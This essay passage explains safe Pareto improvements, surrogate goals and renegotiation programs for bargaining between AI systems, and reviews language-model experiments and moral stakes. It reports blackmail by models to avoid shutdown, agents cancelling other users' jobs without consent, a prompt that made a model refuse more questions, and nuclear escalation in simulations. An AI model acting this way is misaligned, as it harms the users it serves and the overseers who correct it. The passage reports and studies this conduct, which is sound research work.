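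Without Bob's extra option, no token game would help, because every outcome except the crash gives the players a total of 6 and there is nothing more to share. Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by bringing in an outside investor. Alice and Bob agree never to crash. If both dare in the token game, they instead pay the investor a total of 24, which leaves each of them at −9 as before. The investor buys the right to this payment in advance, and Alice and Bob split the price. If each player dares one time in six, the right is worth 24/36, or two-thirds of a unit. Alice and Bob must not learn the price before they play, because they might infer from it something about what the other is likely to do.

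### Why an agent would take part

An SPI makes everyone at least as well off if they all use it, but some agents may still not want to use it. An agent might worry that others will bargain harder once they know it is willing to accept a fallback. DiGiovanni and colleagues studied this problem in a setting where each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting.

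In their scheme, a player can wrap the program it would otherwise have used (its default) in a *renegotiation program*. If the other player's program doesn't renegotiate, the renegotiation program follows the default. If both programs renegotiate, they work out what their defaults would do against each other. When the result would be wasteful, each program proposes an outcome at least as good for both players. If the proposals match, the programs carry out that outcome. Otherwise, they go back to their defaults.

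Suppose two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting between Alice and Bob. One slot is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, another is worth 1 to Alice and 3 to Bob, and a third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite, there is no meeting and both get nothing. Renegotiation could move them to the third slot. DiGiovanni also gives an example in which two agents negotiate over how much influence each will have on the values of a successor AI. One demands half, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands but fall back on trying to take over without the device.

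DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, each player can expect to do at least as well with some renegotiation program as with any program that doesn't renegotiate. The most important assumption is that players are certain nobody will punish renegotiation, meaning that if renegotiation fails, the opponent's program responds to a renegotiation program just as it would have responded to that program's default. The result follows because a player gets what it would have got anyway if renegotiation fails, and at least as much if it succeeds.

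In a second theorem, each program proposes a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program, and a fixed rule picks one from the overlap. Under similar assumptions, players will prefer programs that guarantee each of them at least its lowest payoff across all efficient outcomes, meaning outcomes that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. These lowest payoffs are called the *Pareto meet minimum*. In the scheduling example, each player's is 1.

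In the example where the threat does 200 of harm, the efficient outcomes range from no concession to complete concession. The target would therefore lose no more than 100 and the threatener would lose nothing, if an outcome with those payoffs is available. Without renegotiation, the target loses 200 and the threatener loses 20 when a threat is refused. A player can offer this fallback because the opponent does no better than if the player had surrendered completely, so the opponent shouldn't gain by being stubborn. DiGiovanni and colleagues also showed that their method can't guarantee more than this minimum.

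The theorems assume that players submit their programs at the same time, know each other's payoffs, and can read each other's code precisely. Players also need to verify how an opponent would have behaved towards a different program, which is harder than checking what it does. DiGiovanni's later agenda identifies a flaw in one of the algorithms. The algorithm offers its fallback unconditionally, so an opponent risks little by bargaining harder. Making the offer conditional appears to solve this, but the researchers have not yet confirmed it formally.

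### When the threatener knows more than the target

Surrogate goals face a more basic problem if the target doesn't know how hard each threat would be for the threatener to carry out. The principal may choose an outcome that seems as easy to bring about as the real harm, but the threatener knows it is harder and will therefore ignore the surrogate goal.

Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, modelled this problem. Let θₒ be the threatener's payoff from carrying out a threat against the original goal and θₛ its payoff from carrying out a surrogate threat. Only the threatener knows these numbers, and it chooses the surrogate threat if θₛ is greater. If an executed threat does harm *T* and the threatener follows through with probability *p*, the surrogate goal saves the target an average of

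*p* × *T* × P(θₛ > θₒ).

The principal can improve the odds by choosing a surrogate goal that is cheaper to attack, but this strengthens the threatener's bargaining position. Baumann used the Nash bargaining solution to estimate the average cost to the target as

½ × *k* × E[max(θₛ − θₒ, 0)],

where *k* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how credible the threat is. In Baumann's example, both payoffs follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the surrogate threat is cheaper by μ on average. The formulas give these results:

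| Average discount (μ) | Chance that the threatener switches | E[max(θₛ − θₒ, 0)] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 76% | 1.20 |
| 2 | 92% | 2.05 |
| 3 | 98% | 3.01 |

If the target knew the threatener's costs, a tiny discount would be enough to deflect every threat. When those costs are private, the principal has to give up more and more bargaining power for each further improvement.

This can still be very worthwhile. Suppose again that an executed threat does 200 of harm and that the threatener follows through 70% of the time. If each payoff has a standard deviation of 5, a discount of 10 would deflect 92% of threats and spare the target about 129 of expected harm per threat. The target would lose at most about 5 from its weaker bargaining position. These figures leave out any new threats that the discount attracts, and the tradeoff is much less favorable if the harm is small. Private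 information is therefore a serious objection to using surrogate goals in minor disputes, but a weaker one in the catastrophic cases that advocates care about most.

It is also difficult to convince a threatener that the surrogate goal is real. People usually infer what an agent wants from what it does. For example, an agent that often acts to avoid death probably wants to live. But the principal doesn't want the AI to waste resources on its surrogate goal when nobody is making threats. As Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, an AI that avoids this waste gives observers little evidence that the goal is real. To give them more, the AI could spend a little on the goal anyway, or its developers could build it so that anyone can inspect its goals.

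However, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency through inspection may also make aggressive commitments more credible, and therefore more attractive. To look tough, an AI might even turn down an SPI that would benefit it. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave open what happens when players move in turn and the decision to use a renegotiation program reveals private information.

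### Better than the default, but not necessarily the best choice

In the earlier example, a surrogate goal reduced the target's expected loss from 170 to 30. That makes it better than the default, but not necessarily better than the principal's other options. A refusal policy would reduce the loss to zero if every threatener learned about it in time and responded to it. The principal could also combine a surrogate goal with a tougher bargaining stance.

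DiGiovanni discusses a general version of this problem, which Oesterheld raised as a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs. The delegation version compares an SPI only with delegating to representatives who have their principals' true preferences, not with all the other instructions the principals could have given.

Oesterheld's suggested solution is for the principal to give the AI a surrogate goal before anyone decides on refusal policies and other commitments. An AI that already takes surrogate threats seriously then chooses the bargaining stance. This works only if nobody has made the important commitments beforehand.

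Another solution is to find a transformation that improves on *any* program. DiGiovanni and colleagues designed renegotiation to do this. A principal that prefers a refusal policy can use it as the default and add renegotiation to it. This closes the gap more convincingly because there is no longer a special default to argue about, but it assumes that nobody punishes renegotiation.

The agents may also disagree about which SPI to use. A simulated war saves the two AIs 20 units between them, and each might insist on an arrangement that gives it most of the saving. If neither gives way, they fight the real war. The Pareto meet minimum partly solves this, because players can agree on at least that much without settling who gets the rest. Even an SPI that an AI dislikes may be far better for it than a war.

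Sauerberg and Oesterheld treated this choice as a bargaining problem of its own and measured how difficult it would be in randomly generated games. The players tended to agree more easily on SPIs that change their representatives' preferences. Allowing payments made agreement harder, since the players could then haggle over how to divide the gains. The calculations assume that each player knows how much the other values every SPI, but real agents would have reasons to hide or exaggerate this.

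### Protection may encourage higher demands

People with good insurance may take more risks, which economists call *moral hazard*. Similarly, an AI that expects an SPI to make conflicts less harmful might demand more or refuse more often. The definition of an SPI allows this, because it only compares outcomes for a given set of original programs, and agents might choose different original programs if they knew that an SPI was coming.

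The guaranteed fallback in the threat example shows how this could go wrong. Without renegotiation, the threatener would lose 8 on average from a threat with only a 10% chance of success, so it would not make the threat. If it loses nothing when the target refuses, it gains 10 on average from the same threat. The target, which would otherwise have faced no threat, could now lose 100 whether it concedes or not. The SPI would have made the target worse off, even though the SPI improves on every given pair of programs.

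Targets could also take advantage of the protection. One critic illustrates this with bandits who rob a merchant's caravan. By default, the bandits are armed, the caravan gives in, and each side gets a payoff of 3. With an SPI, the bandits come unarmed, the caravan gives in as though they were armed, and each side gets 4. But a merchant who knows that the bandits will be unarmed can tell the caravan to resist, which gives the merchant 9 and the bandits −1. Bandits who expect this will keep their weapons.

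This can happen without merchants planning it. If they choose their guards somewhat at random, those who happen to hire stubborn guards will do better once robberies are less dangerous, and others may copy them. AI developers could drift towards more aggressive AIs in the same way, and it would be hard to prove that SPIs were the reason.

Defenders of SPIs reply that this is less of a problem when a single agent makes all the later decisions. An AI that truly has a surrogate goal won't treat surrogate threats as harmless, because they threaten something it cares about. In an isolated dispute, people could arrange something similar by sending lawyers whose pay depends on the results of the modified game. The lawyers would then have good reason to ignore a client who begged them to be tougher. But the client might have picked a tougher lawyer to begin with, so the reply works best when nobody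 has had much time to prepare.

DiGiovanni's agenda proposes two conditions that would address moral hazard more generally. An agent satisfies one of them, *participation independence*, if it makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part in the SPI. The counterpart then has no reason to fear that joining will weaken its position. In the simultaneous setting that DiGiovanni and colleagues studied, their renegotiation programs always satisfy this condition because neither player can react to the other's choice of program when choosing its own.

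The agent could still raise its demands against everyone. Suppose an AI would normally demand 50% of a resource, but demands 60% from everybody because it expects most others to use SPIs. Its demand doesn't depend on whether a particular counterpart takes part, so it satisfies participation independence. But a counterpart that doesn't use SPIs now faces a higher demand, and refusing it would lead to a real war.

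*Foreknowledge independence* rules out this behaviour. An agent satisfies it if it makes the same demands it would have made had it known beforehand that its counterpart wouldn't take part. The AI in this example would have demanded only 50% in that case, so it must demand 50% now. This means that giving an AI an SPI won't backfire by making it more aggressive towards agents that don't use one.

Foreknowledge independence is probably much harder to achieve. DiGiovanni quotes Oesterheld's concern about a person who plans to give an AI surrogate goals in 20 years. Until then, the plan changes many of the person's decisions, including how they train AI systems. To check for foreknowledge independence, a counterpart would have to know what this person would have done without the plan. It is also unclear whether agents need foreknowledge independence. Some researchers consider it important, but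 DiGiovanni acknowledges that nobody has stated a precise argument for it.

### What more research could settle

The theorems show that mutually beneficial arrangements exist and that, in an idealised setting, agents would choose them, but not that real AIs will meet the assumptions. For example, an AI that knows a surrogate threat is harmless to its principal might not play the modified game as it would have played the original. Experiments on language models are a better way to investigate this than further proofs.

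Computation is probably not the main obstacle. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that finding SPIs in the delegation version is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. But their later paper, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), gives an efficient method for determining whether one game is a safe improvement on another under natural assumptions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also give fast methods for finding the best token games.

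Several of the more important claims are still conjectures. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that agents would still want to renegotiate if they didn't all commit at the same time, but the researchers have yet to check this carefully. DiGiovanni also hopes that surrogate goals could remove the need to verify how an opponent would have behaved in other circumstances. If an AI has a surrogate goal and makes all its own bargaining decisions, its counterparts might only need to verify the goal.

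The theory is still advancing quickly, and a fairly simple new idea, token games with payments, has made SPIs available in many more situations. Sauerberg and Oesterheld searched for SPIs in 350,000 random two-player games, with between three and nine options for each player. Changing the representatives' preferences, as in the original delegation version, produced an SPI in only about 6% of the games, while token games with payments did so in about 46%. However, roughly seven in ten of these SPIs benefit only one player and leave the other exactly as well off as before, and random games may not resemble disputes between AIs.

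History offers some weak evidence about whether SPIs can work in practice. DiGiovanni's precedents include single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, and counting coup, a custom of some Native American peoples in which warriors won honour by touching an enemy without killing him. But if SPIs are so useful, it is odd that people don't use them more often. One explanation is that people find it hard to make binding commitments. A king whose champion loses, for example, can still order his army to attack. AIs may be better at making such commitments, but they would still face the problem of higher demands.

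More research would therefore probably produce useful answers, especially about the order in which developers should take these steps. If foreknowledge independence is necessary, an AI may need its surrogate goal before anyone makes bargaining commitments on its behalf, whereas developers have more freedom over the order if participation independence is enough. Further theorems about agents that can read each other's code perfectly would be less useful unless they relaxed the assumptions about simultaneous commitment and punishment. None of this work can show how much harm SPIs would prevent, which depends on how often AIs would otherwise carry out threats and whether they would bargain the same way once protected.

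## What tests on language models show so far

A surrogate goal works only if the AI concedes to harmless threats about as often as it would have conceded to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues tried to get language models to do this. They knew of no earlier experiment on surrogate goals.

### Burned money and pineapple pizzas

The researchers used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, David runs a restaurant, and a fraudulent company called ScamCo demands that he buy an expensive listing in its directory. ScamCo threatens either to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant (the real threat) or to burn the same amount of its own money (the surrogate threat). Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. An AI with the right surrogate goal should respond to the surrogate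 threat as it would to the real one, and ignore the pointless threat.

A sensible baseline was surprisingly hard to get. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, which makes a surrogate goal trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The researchers therefore wrote long instructions telling the models always to concede to highly effective threats and never to silly ones. The resulting concession rates are poor evidence of how often models would concede without such instructions.

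The simplest way to add the surrogate goal was a prompt that explained the idea and gave examples of surrogate threats, real threats and non-threats.

A more elaborate method split the task into three steps, each with its own prompt. The model first checked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat. If it did, the model translated it into the corresponding real threat, so that burning money became spreading rumours. The model then made a decision. The final prompt didn't mention surrogate goals and contained only an ordinary threat, so if detection and translation were perfect, responses to surrogate and real threats would match by construction. One variant used a model trained on 71 of the scenarios to do the translation.

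The remaining method was fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples. The researchers showed GPT-3.5 a surrogate threat and trained it to give the answer a model had given to the matching real threat. They used 69 scenarios for training and the other 32 for testing. Training on GPT-3.5's own answers worked better than training on answers from the more powerful GPT-4.

### How closely the responses matched

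For each scenario, let *p*₀ be the probability that the original model concedes to the real threat, and *p*ₛ the probability that the modified model concedes to the surrogate threat. The main measure is the mean squared difference across scenarios:

E[(*p*ₛ − *p*₀)²].

A squared difference of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about three percentage points. The researchers estimated each probability from 20 answers per scenario, so chance alone would make two estimates differ. If a model conceded exactly 30% of the time to both threats, the squared difference between the estimates would still average 0.021, the equivalent of a 14-point gap. The researchers subtracted this sampling error, so some of their estimates of the squared difference are slightly negative.

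Fine-tuning gave the closest match, the three-step method came close behind, and the simple prompt did far worse. Fine-tuning's narrow lead means little because GPT-3.5 was the only model fine-tuned, and it refused so many translation requests that the three-step method produced answers for only 55 of 101 scenarios. The large gap between the simple prompt and the other two methods is more reliable.

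Conflicting instructions may explain part of that gap. The general instructions tell the model to ignore any threat that doesn't harm the user, and give the example of someone threatening to waste their own resources. A model with the simple prompt has to reconcile this with an instruction to take threats to burn money seriously. In the three-step method, the model that makes the decision doesn't face this conflict.

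Small errors can matter. In the earlier example, where the target concedes to real threats 30% of the time, an AI that conceded to surrogate threats only 27% of the time would cut the threatener's expected gain from 16 to 12.4. The surrogate threat would have to cost the threatener about 15 instead of 20 to make up the difference. But a threatener would need to watch thousands of responses to detect a three-point gap reliably. The squared measure also treats errors in both directions alike, although conceding too rarely drives threateners back to real harm and conceding too often gives away the principal's money.

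### Behaviour when nobody makes a threat

This surrogate goal shouldn't make an AI more likely to interfere when people burn money without threatening anyone, as some artists have done. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with another 1,216 scenarios in which the AI could stop money from burning but nobody was using the fire as a threat. Some were deliberately tricky, such as a bush fire "threatening" a house full of cash. The table gives the approximate change in how likely the models were to intervene.

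| Method | Change in behaviour outside threats |
|---|---|
| Three-step method | at most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | just over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | about 9% |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | over 10% |

The three-step method does well because it intervenes only when it detects a surrogate threat. Both this method and fine-tuning preserved the models' responses to real threats and had at most a very small effect on their scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse on some of these tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it did no such damage to GPT-4.

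Overall, the researchers favour the three-step method. That seems right for the models they tested, but it is less clear that the method suits an AI that negotiates over weeks and remembers what it has seen. The researchers separated the steps partly because they worried that a model would be less willing to concede if it knew that the threatened outcome couldn't hurt its user. A more capable AI should be better at detection and translation, but it would also be harder to keep it from learning this.

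### What a real negotiation would add

The models in the experiment could only give in or refuse. A real David might respond to the rumours with a publicity campaign of his own, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burned money would be. A real threat might also involve a third party whom the surrogate threat doesn't affect. In such cases, researchers would have to decide what the right behaviour is before they could train or test for it.

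More seriously, the experiment had no live threatener to convince. The three-step method may have an advantage in convincing one, since another party could read its prompts and code more easily than interpret a model's internal workings. But the principal could switch the code off once the threatener had committed to burning money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract using surrogate threats and real ones. Such a test would come much closer to showing that surrogate goals work.

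All the models were from the generation of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, and the researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024. The results are therefore best read as a lower limit on how well developers could train a model to behave this way in a single decision. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model would keep behaving this way through a long dispute with an opponent looking for loopholes.

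### Newer models making threats

Newer models can bargain. *PieArena* (2026), which tests language models on negotiation exercises from business schools, found that the best agents perform about as well as MBA students. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from the previous year in which some models blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown. These experiments don't show that the models would have carried out their threats if the user had refused.

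The most detailed evidence on escalation comes from a simulation called Project Kahn, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, for a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Their actions did not have to match their announcements.

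At least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and 95% of games involved the use of tactical nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two the game's random accidents raised an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to the maximum. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

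Every model refused to concede anything throughout the games, yet they all kept threatening one another. This is some evidence against the view that a firm policy of refusal makes threats disappear. However, nobody had told the models about their opponents' policy beforehand, and they could use nuclear weapons to take territory by force as well as to extract concessions. The games therefore don't test threats against a target that the threatener knows will refuse.

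The high rates of nuclear use shouldn't be taken as forecasts. The models were playing fictional leaders, and the instructions described some of these leaders as unpredictable or tolerant of risk. In some scenarios, the aggressor was told that its opportunity might not come again. The models were also playing a game, which rewards winning and puts no real lives at risk.

The differences between conditions are more informative. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's escalation typically peaked a little above nuclear signalling, and it lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, its escalation typically peaked at strategic nuclear threats, and it won 75% of its games. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. Even so, a developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have badly misjudged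 it. A surrogate goal that works in calm conditions might fail in the same way when an AI is about to lose something important.

Payne's results also suggest that credibility may not keep the peace. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, yet they reached the nuclear level by turn 4 and the game ended by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but played for 40 turns without going beyond signalling. Each pair played only one game, but the results fit the earlier worry that tools for making believable promises can serve aggression just as well. They also suggest that what agents credibly commit to matters more than whether they are believed.

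All the games were in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) investigates whether prompting models in another language can make them more restrained by drawing on different cultural associations in their training data. If the prompt's language has a large effect, that would be another reason not to treat any single escalation rate as a fixed property of a model.

### Agents that miss a good compromise

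AIs can also waste resources without threatening anyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, in which each user had their own agent, with a single agent that served everybody. The 77 scenarios involved a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue for merging software changes. The users' requests competed, but a useful compromise was usually available.

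The teams did worse than a single agent in all four settings. When up to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not. Many agents in the larger teams never did anything. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so training agents only to maximise the group's output might encourage them to override one another.

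This is a problem for the simple argument that capable agents will find a mutually beneficial deal if one exists, because the agents were individually competent and still missed good deals. But the failures often had mundane causes, and simple instructions fixed some of them. In the clinic test, Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on same-day bookings for urgent patients, to act on information from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending a call. The success rate for Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

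Another successful fix was a check that made an agent read its peers' messages before committing. A similar check could prevent some commitment races. But somebody would have to control the platform that both agents use, and rival companies or governments might not accept that. More communication doesn't always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%), although they could still leave notes in shared patient records.

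### Testing whether models would rule out an SPI

None of these studies examines lock-out, the danger that CLR emphasises most. DiGiovanni plans to test for it directly. Some of the tests would check whether a model recommends commitments that would rule out SPIs, including when a user asks for one, and whether it suggests an SPI when one would clearly help. Others would examine its understanding, since a model might misidentify SPIs even after reading a definition, reject one because of a confused argument about the other side's incentives, or treat an open question in the theory as settled. It might also rush into a high-stakes decision without looking for alternatives, despite having the time and tools to do so.

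The tests would begin with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations in which models give instructions to subagents. Later versions might use Project Kahn or Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy that rewards players for spending on their citizens' welfare rather than armies. The researchers also want to see whether simple help, such as giving a model good material about SPIs to read, improves its behaviour.

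Researchers have deliberately focused on correcting plain mistakes in reasoning, because this is less likely to have large unintended effects than training a model to bargain differently across the board. But the theory hasn't settled what counts as a mistake. A model that turns down an SPI because it expects the other side to raise its demands may be confused, or it may have noticed the problem of moral hazard. Researchers can use the tests to identify clear failures only where they already know the right answer, which may leave out the hardest and most important cases.

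This work is at an early stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions a brief report on its first tests of whether models will make such commitments, but in its summer update it gives no failure rates and says a shortage of people is limiting progress. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, sets out a workflow, next steps and a rough account of which failures are unambiguous, and invites collaborators. For now, the case for this research rests mainly on the argument that such failures would do serious harm, and there is little public evidence about how common they are.

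### What may carry over to more capable AIs

Of language models' failures, failures of understanding are the least likely to last. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not trained to be a helpful assistant, launched a full nuclear attack and explained, "I just want to have peace in the world." Two years later, the models in Project Kahn reasoned fluently about credibility and reputation but still escalated. Future models will probably have little trouble telling a surrogate threat from a real one, so tests of that ability will soon stop being useful.

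A model's inclinations may depend more on its training than on its intelligence. GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini played very differently with similar information and options. This makes it hard to predict how later AIs will bargain. But these differences, along with Oesterheld and colleagues' success with fine-tuning, suggest that developers can influence how AIs bargain, which would make the problem more tractable.

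The least explored question is what models do when they can make binding commitments and inspect one another. Most of the theory is about such agents, and researchers can already study simple versions with current models. They could let model agents issue irrevocable instructions to subagents, delay when each side sees the other's instructions, and count how often both demand too much. They could then add a surrogate goal or a renegotiation program and see whether the demands rise. Repeating these tests on each new generation would show whether the problem shrinks as models improve.

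Tests so far give reasonable evidence that developers could give an AI something that behaves like a surrogate goal in simple situations. This supports the advocates' claim that their remedies are practical, but it also makes the work look less urgent. If 69 training scenarios are enough, a developer could add the goal shortly before it was needed, unless an earlier commitment had already made it useless.

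## How much is at stake, and whether the risk is too speculative

Even an easy-to-implement remedy is worth little if it prevents little harm. Protecting Bob from $100 of hostile advertising would not justify redirecting AI research. The case for prioritizing this work depends on much larger threats, and critics doubt that such threats are likely and that anyone can usefully plan for them.

### Why a threat might aim at suffering

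A threatener gets the most leverage from a harm that the target hates and that takes few resources to inflict. This might be damage to a business owner's reputation or, if the target cares about others, the suffering of others. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives an example in which Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources, which she will then use for things he doesn't value. She could also threaten to destroy something he likes, but the essay treats this as less worrying because causing a specific harm, such as animal suffering, generally gives her more leverage for the same resources.

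CLR suspects that threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected future suffering, partly because technology could greatly increase the harm a threatener can do. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* cites factory farming as a precedent. People killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat in the 1970s and about 70 billion in 2020. If civilisation spreads through space or creates minds that run on computers, there could be vastly more beings to hurt. Philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could suffer, and the argument is much weaker if those minds can't.

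Many people expect technology to reduce suffering instead, since it makes painless alternatives cheaper. Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, sees some merit in this argument but notes that it doesn't cover escalating conflicts or malice. A farmer might switch to meat grown without animals if it cost the same, but a threatener has no use for a painless alternative, because the threat works only if the target minds the outcome.

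It is less clear that threats would be astronomically large. Suppose a target would lose 100 units of value by conceding. It has reason to concede only if the expected harm from refusing is more than 100, so the threatened harm must be above 200 if the target sees a 50% chance that the threatener will follow through, and above 10,000 if it sees a 1% chance. A threatener that threatens no more harm than it needs to will therefore threaten astronomical harm mainly when it demands something of astronomical value or when the target thinks it is very unlikely to follow through.

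Real threateners may threaten more harm than they need to, because they don't know exactly how stubborn the target is. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* mentions that a threatener might make its threat as big as possible to force the target to give in. The advocates are also thinking of AIs that bargain over the resources of whole galaxies, where even a proportionate threat would be enormous. The argument that the stakes are this large therefore depends on who will control such resources and whether they will still be making threats by then.

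### How the answer changes with the moral view

Suppose that a fraction *f* of all resources goes into carrying out threats and the rest produces good things. Let *w* be the number of units of resources that must go to good things to make up for one unit spent on the worst harms. If a future without executed threats has a value of 1 and extinction has a value of 0, the value of the future is

(1 − *f*) − *wf*.

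Executed threats therefore reduce the value of the future by *f*(1 + *w*), and the future becomes no better than extinction when *f* reaches 1/(1 + *w*).

| Moral view | *w* | Loss if threats use 1% of resources | Share at which the future is no better than extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction is about as bad as it gets | 0 | 1% | 100% |
| Happiness and suffering count equally | 1 | 2% | 50% |
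| Suffering counts 10 times as much | 10 | 11% | 9% |
| Suffering counts 100 times as much | 100 | 101% | 1% |

Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that contains the essay, gives the results for weights of 1 and 100. The 1% is an illustration, not a forecast. The second row corresponds to classical utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering. Even a classical utilitarian might need a higher weight, because some terrible things may take far fewer resources to create than anything good enough to compensate for them. Some suffering-focused views hold that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, so no finite weight would represent them.

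These weights explain why Clifton and two co-authors, in their series of posts on conflict between AGIs, consider the case for such work stronger for people who prioritise s-risks. Suppose there is a 1% chance that carrying out threats will use 1% of all resources. For a classical utilitarian, removing that chance is worth as much as cutting the risk of extinction by 0.02 percentage points. For someone who gives suffering 100 times the weight, it is worth about one percentage point. The two could therefore differ by a factor of 50 on how much the work matters, even if they agreed on every fact about AI.

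Suffering-focused researchers also have a reason to concentrate on the worst outcomes, which can account for most expected suffering even when they are unlikely. Suppose there is a 99% chance of a future with 1 unit of suffering and a 1% chance of a future with 1,000 units. The unlikely future accounts for about 10 of the 11 units of expected suffering. If its probability were one in 100,000, it would account for only about 1% of the total. The case for concentrating on the worst futures therefore depends on their being much worse than ordinary ones without being correspondingly rarer.

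A future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones could look excellent to most people, despite containing astronomical suffering. The researcher David Althaus, whose framework Baumann describes, suggests multiplying how much more someone cares about suffering than happiness by how much suffering they expect relative to happiness. If each being counts equally, the ratio of suffering to happiness in this future is one to 10 billion. Only someone who cares over 10 billion times as much about one being's suffering as about another's happiness would think this future is bad overall.

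Executed threats can also matter a great deal on views that don't prioritise suffering. Some people believe that there is a limit to how much value good things can add, however many of them there are. Suppose good things can add at most 100 and bad things can separately subtract at most 100. A rich future civilisation could easily reach the first limit, and then no further good could compensate for an executed threat. Forethought concludes that on such a view the future would probably be worth no more than zero if threats took up a small but meaningful share of resources. If the limit instead applies to the combined total of goods and bads, and they are given similar weight, the same threats hardly matter, because there is plenty of good to offset them.

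After working through several such views, the essay recommends trying hard to prevent executed threats, even if that requires some sacrifice. This is the best available support for the advocates from outside the suffering-focused camp. But the essay shows what would follow if executed threats used a meaningful share of resources, and offers little evidence on whether they will. Forethought also acknowledges that it hasn't studied the problem in depth.

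People who think extinction is about the worst possible outcome have a different reason to worry about threats. They could lose most of their resources by conceding, even if nobody ever carried out a threat. Forethought suspects that people with good values may be especially exposed because they are less likely to make threats themselves. A surrogate goal wouldn't help much, since it leaves the threatener with about as much power to extort. People who hold this view should be more interested in refusal policies or laws against extortion. Forethought doubts that every group would accept such laws or that the laws would be stable, partly because existing legal systems haven't found an objective way to rule out all value-destroying threats.

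People who are unsure which moral view is right may find s-risk reduction attractive because almost every view counts severe suffering as bad. DiGiovanni argues that this makes it a robust priority, and the Center for Reducing Suffering calls it common ground. Others argue that uncertain people should first prevent extinction, so that future generations can work out what matters. DiGiovanni replies that humanity could also lose that chance in a future full of suffering, for example because AIs have taken control. That reply is fair, but people who agree that s-risks are worth preventing can still disagree about how much effort to spend on them. A classical utilitarian, for example, can support preventing s-risks and still rank it far below preventing extinction.

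### What the published probabilities cover

There appears to be no published estimate, from a forecasting group or a survey of experts, of how likely advanced AIs are to carry out catastrophic threats or to enter into catastrophic conflict with each other. Existing estimates cover broader questions.

In a comment published by Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, one forecaster put the chance of superintelligent AI within ten years at about 40%. The forecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause a million deaths if superintelligence arrived and 20% if it didn't, which implies an overall chance of about 40%. These figures cover misuse and AI takeovers as well as wars fought with AI, and even a million deaths would be tiny by the standards of an s-risk. At least one forecaster seems to take large-scale violence involving AI seriously, but the figures don't show how much of it would come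 from threats.

A writer on an AI forum puts the probability of s-risks, in a self-described "wild guess", at a tenth of the chance that several AI systems, rather than one, end up with great power. DiGiovanni gives no number but considers the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction. Since DiGiovanni is among the leading advocates of this work, sceptics and advocates may disagree less about the odds than about how to act on a small but uncertain probability.

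Part of the difficulty is that people define s-risks differently. Baumann's FAQ defines them in one place as events that would cause far more suffering than has ever existed on Earth, and in another as events that are significant relative to expected future suffering. If humanity settled thousands of planets where life was like life on Earth today, the total suffering would meet the first definition, though some people would call that future a success. A forecaster who counts such futures could give a high probability of an s-risk while thinking that catastrophic threats are very unlikely.

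A survey should be able to produce better numbers. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked 135 researchers to assume that AI had caused a catastrophe and judge how it happened. The 75 who responded divided their probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. A similar survey could ask what share of catastrophic AI conflicts would involve a threat being carried out, and how many of those threats would target sentient beings. The answers would still be guesses, but they would show whether specialists disagree by a factor of two or a thousand.

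### Long chains of assumptions

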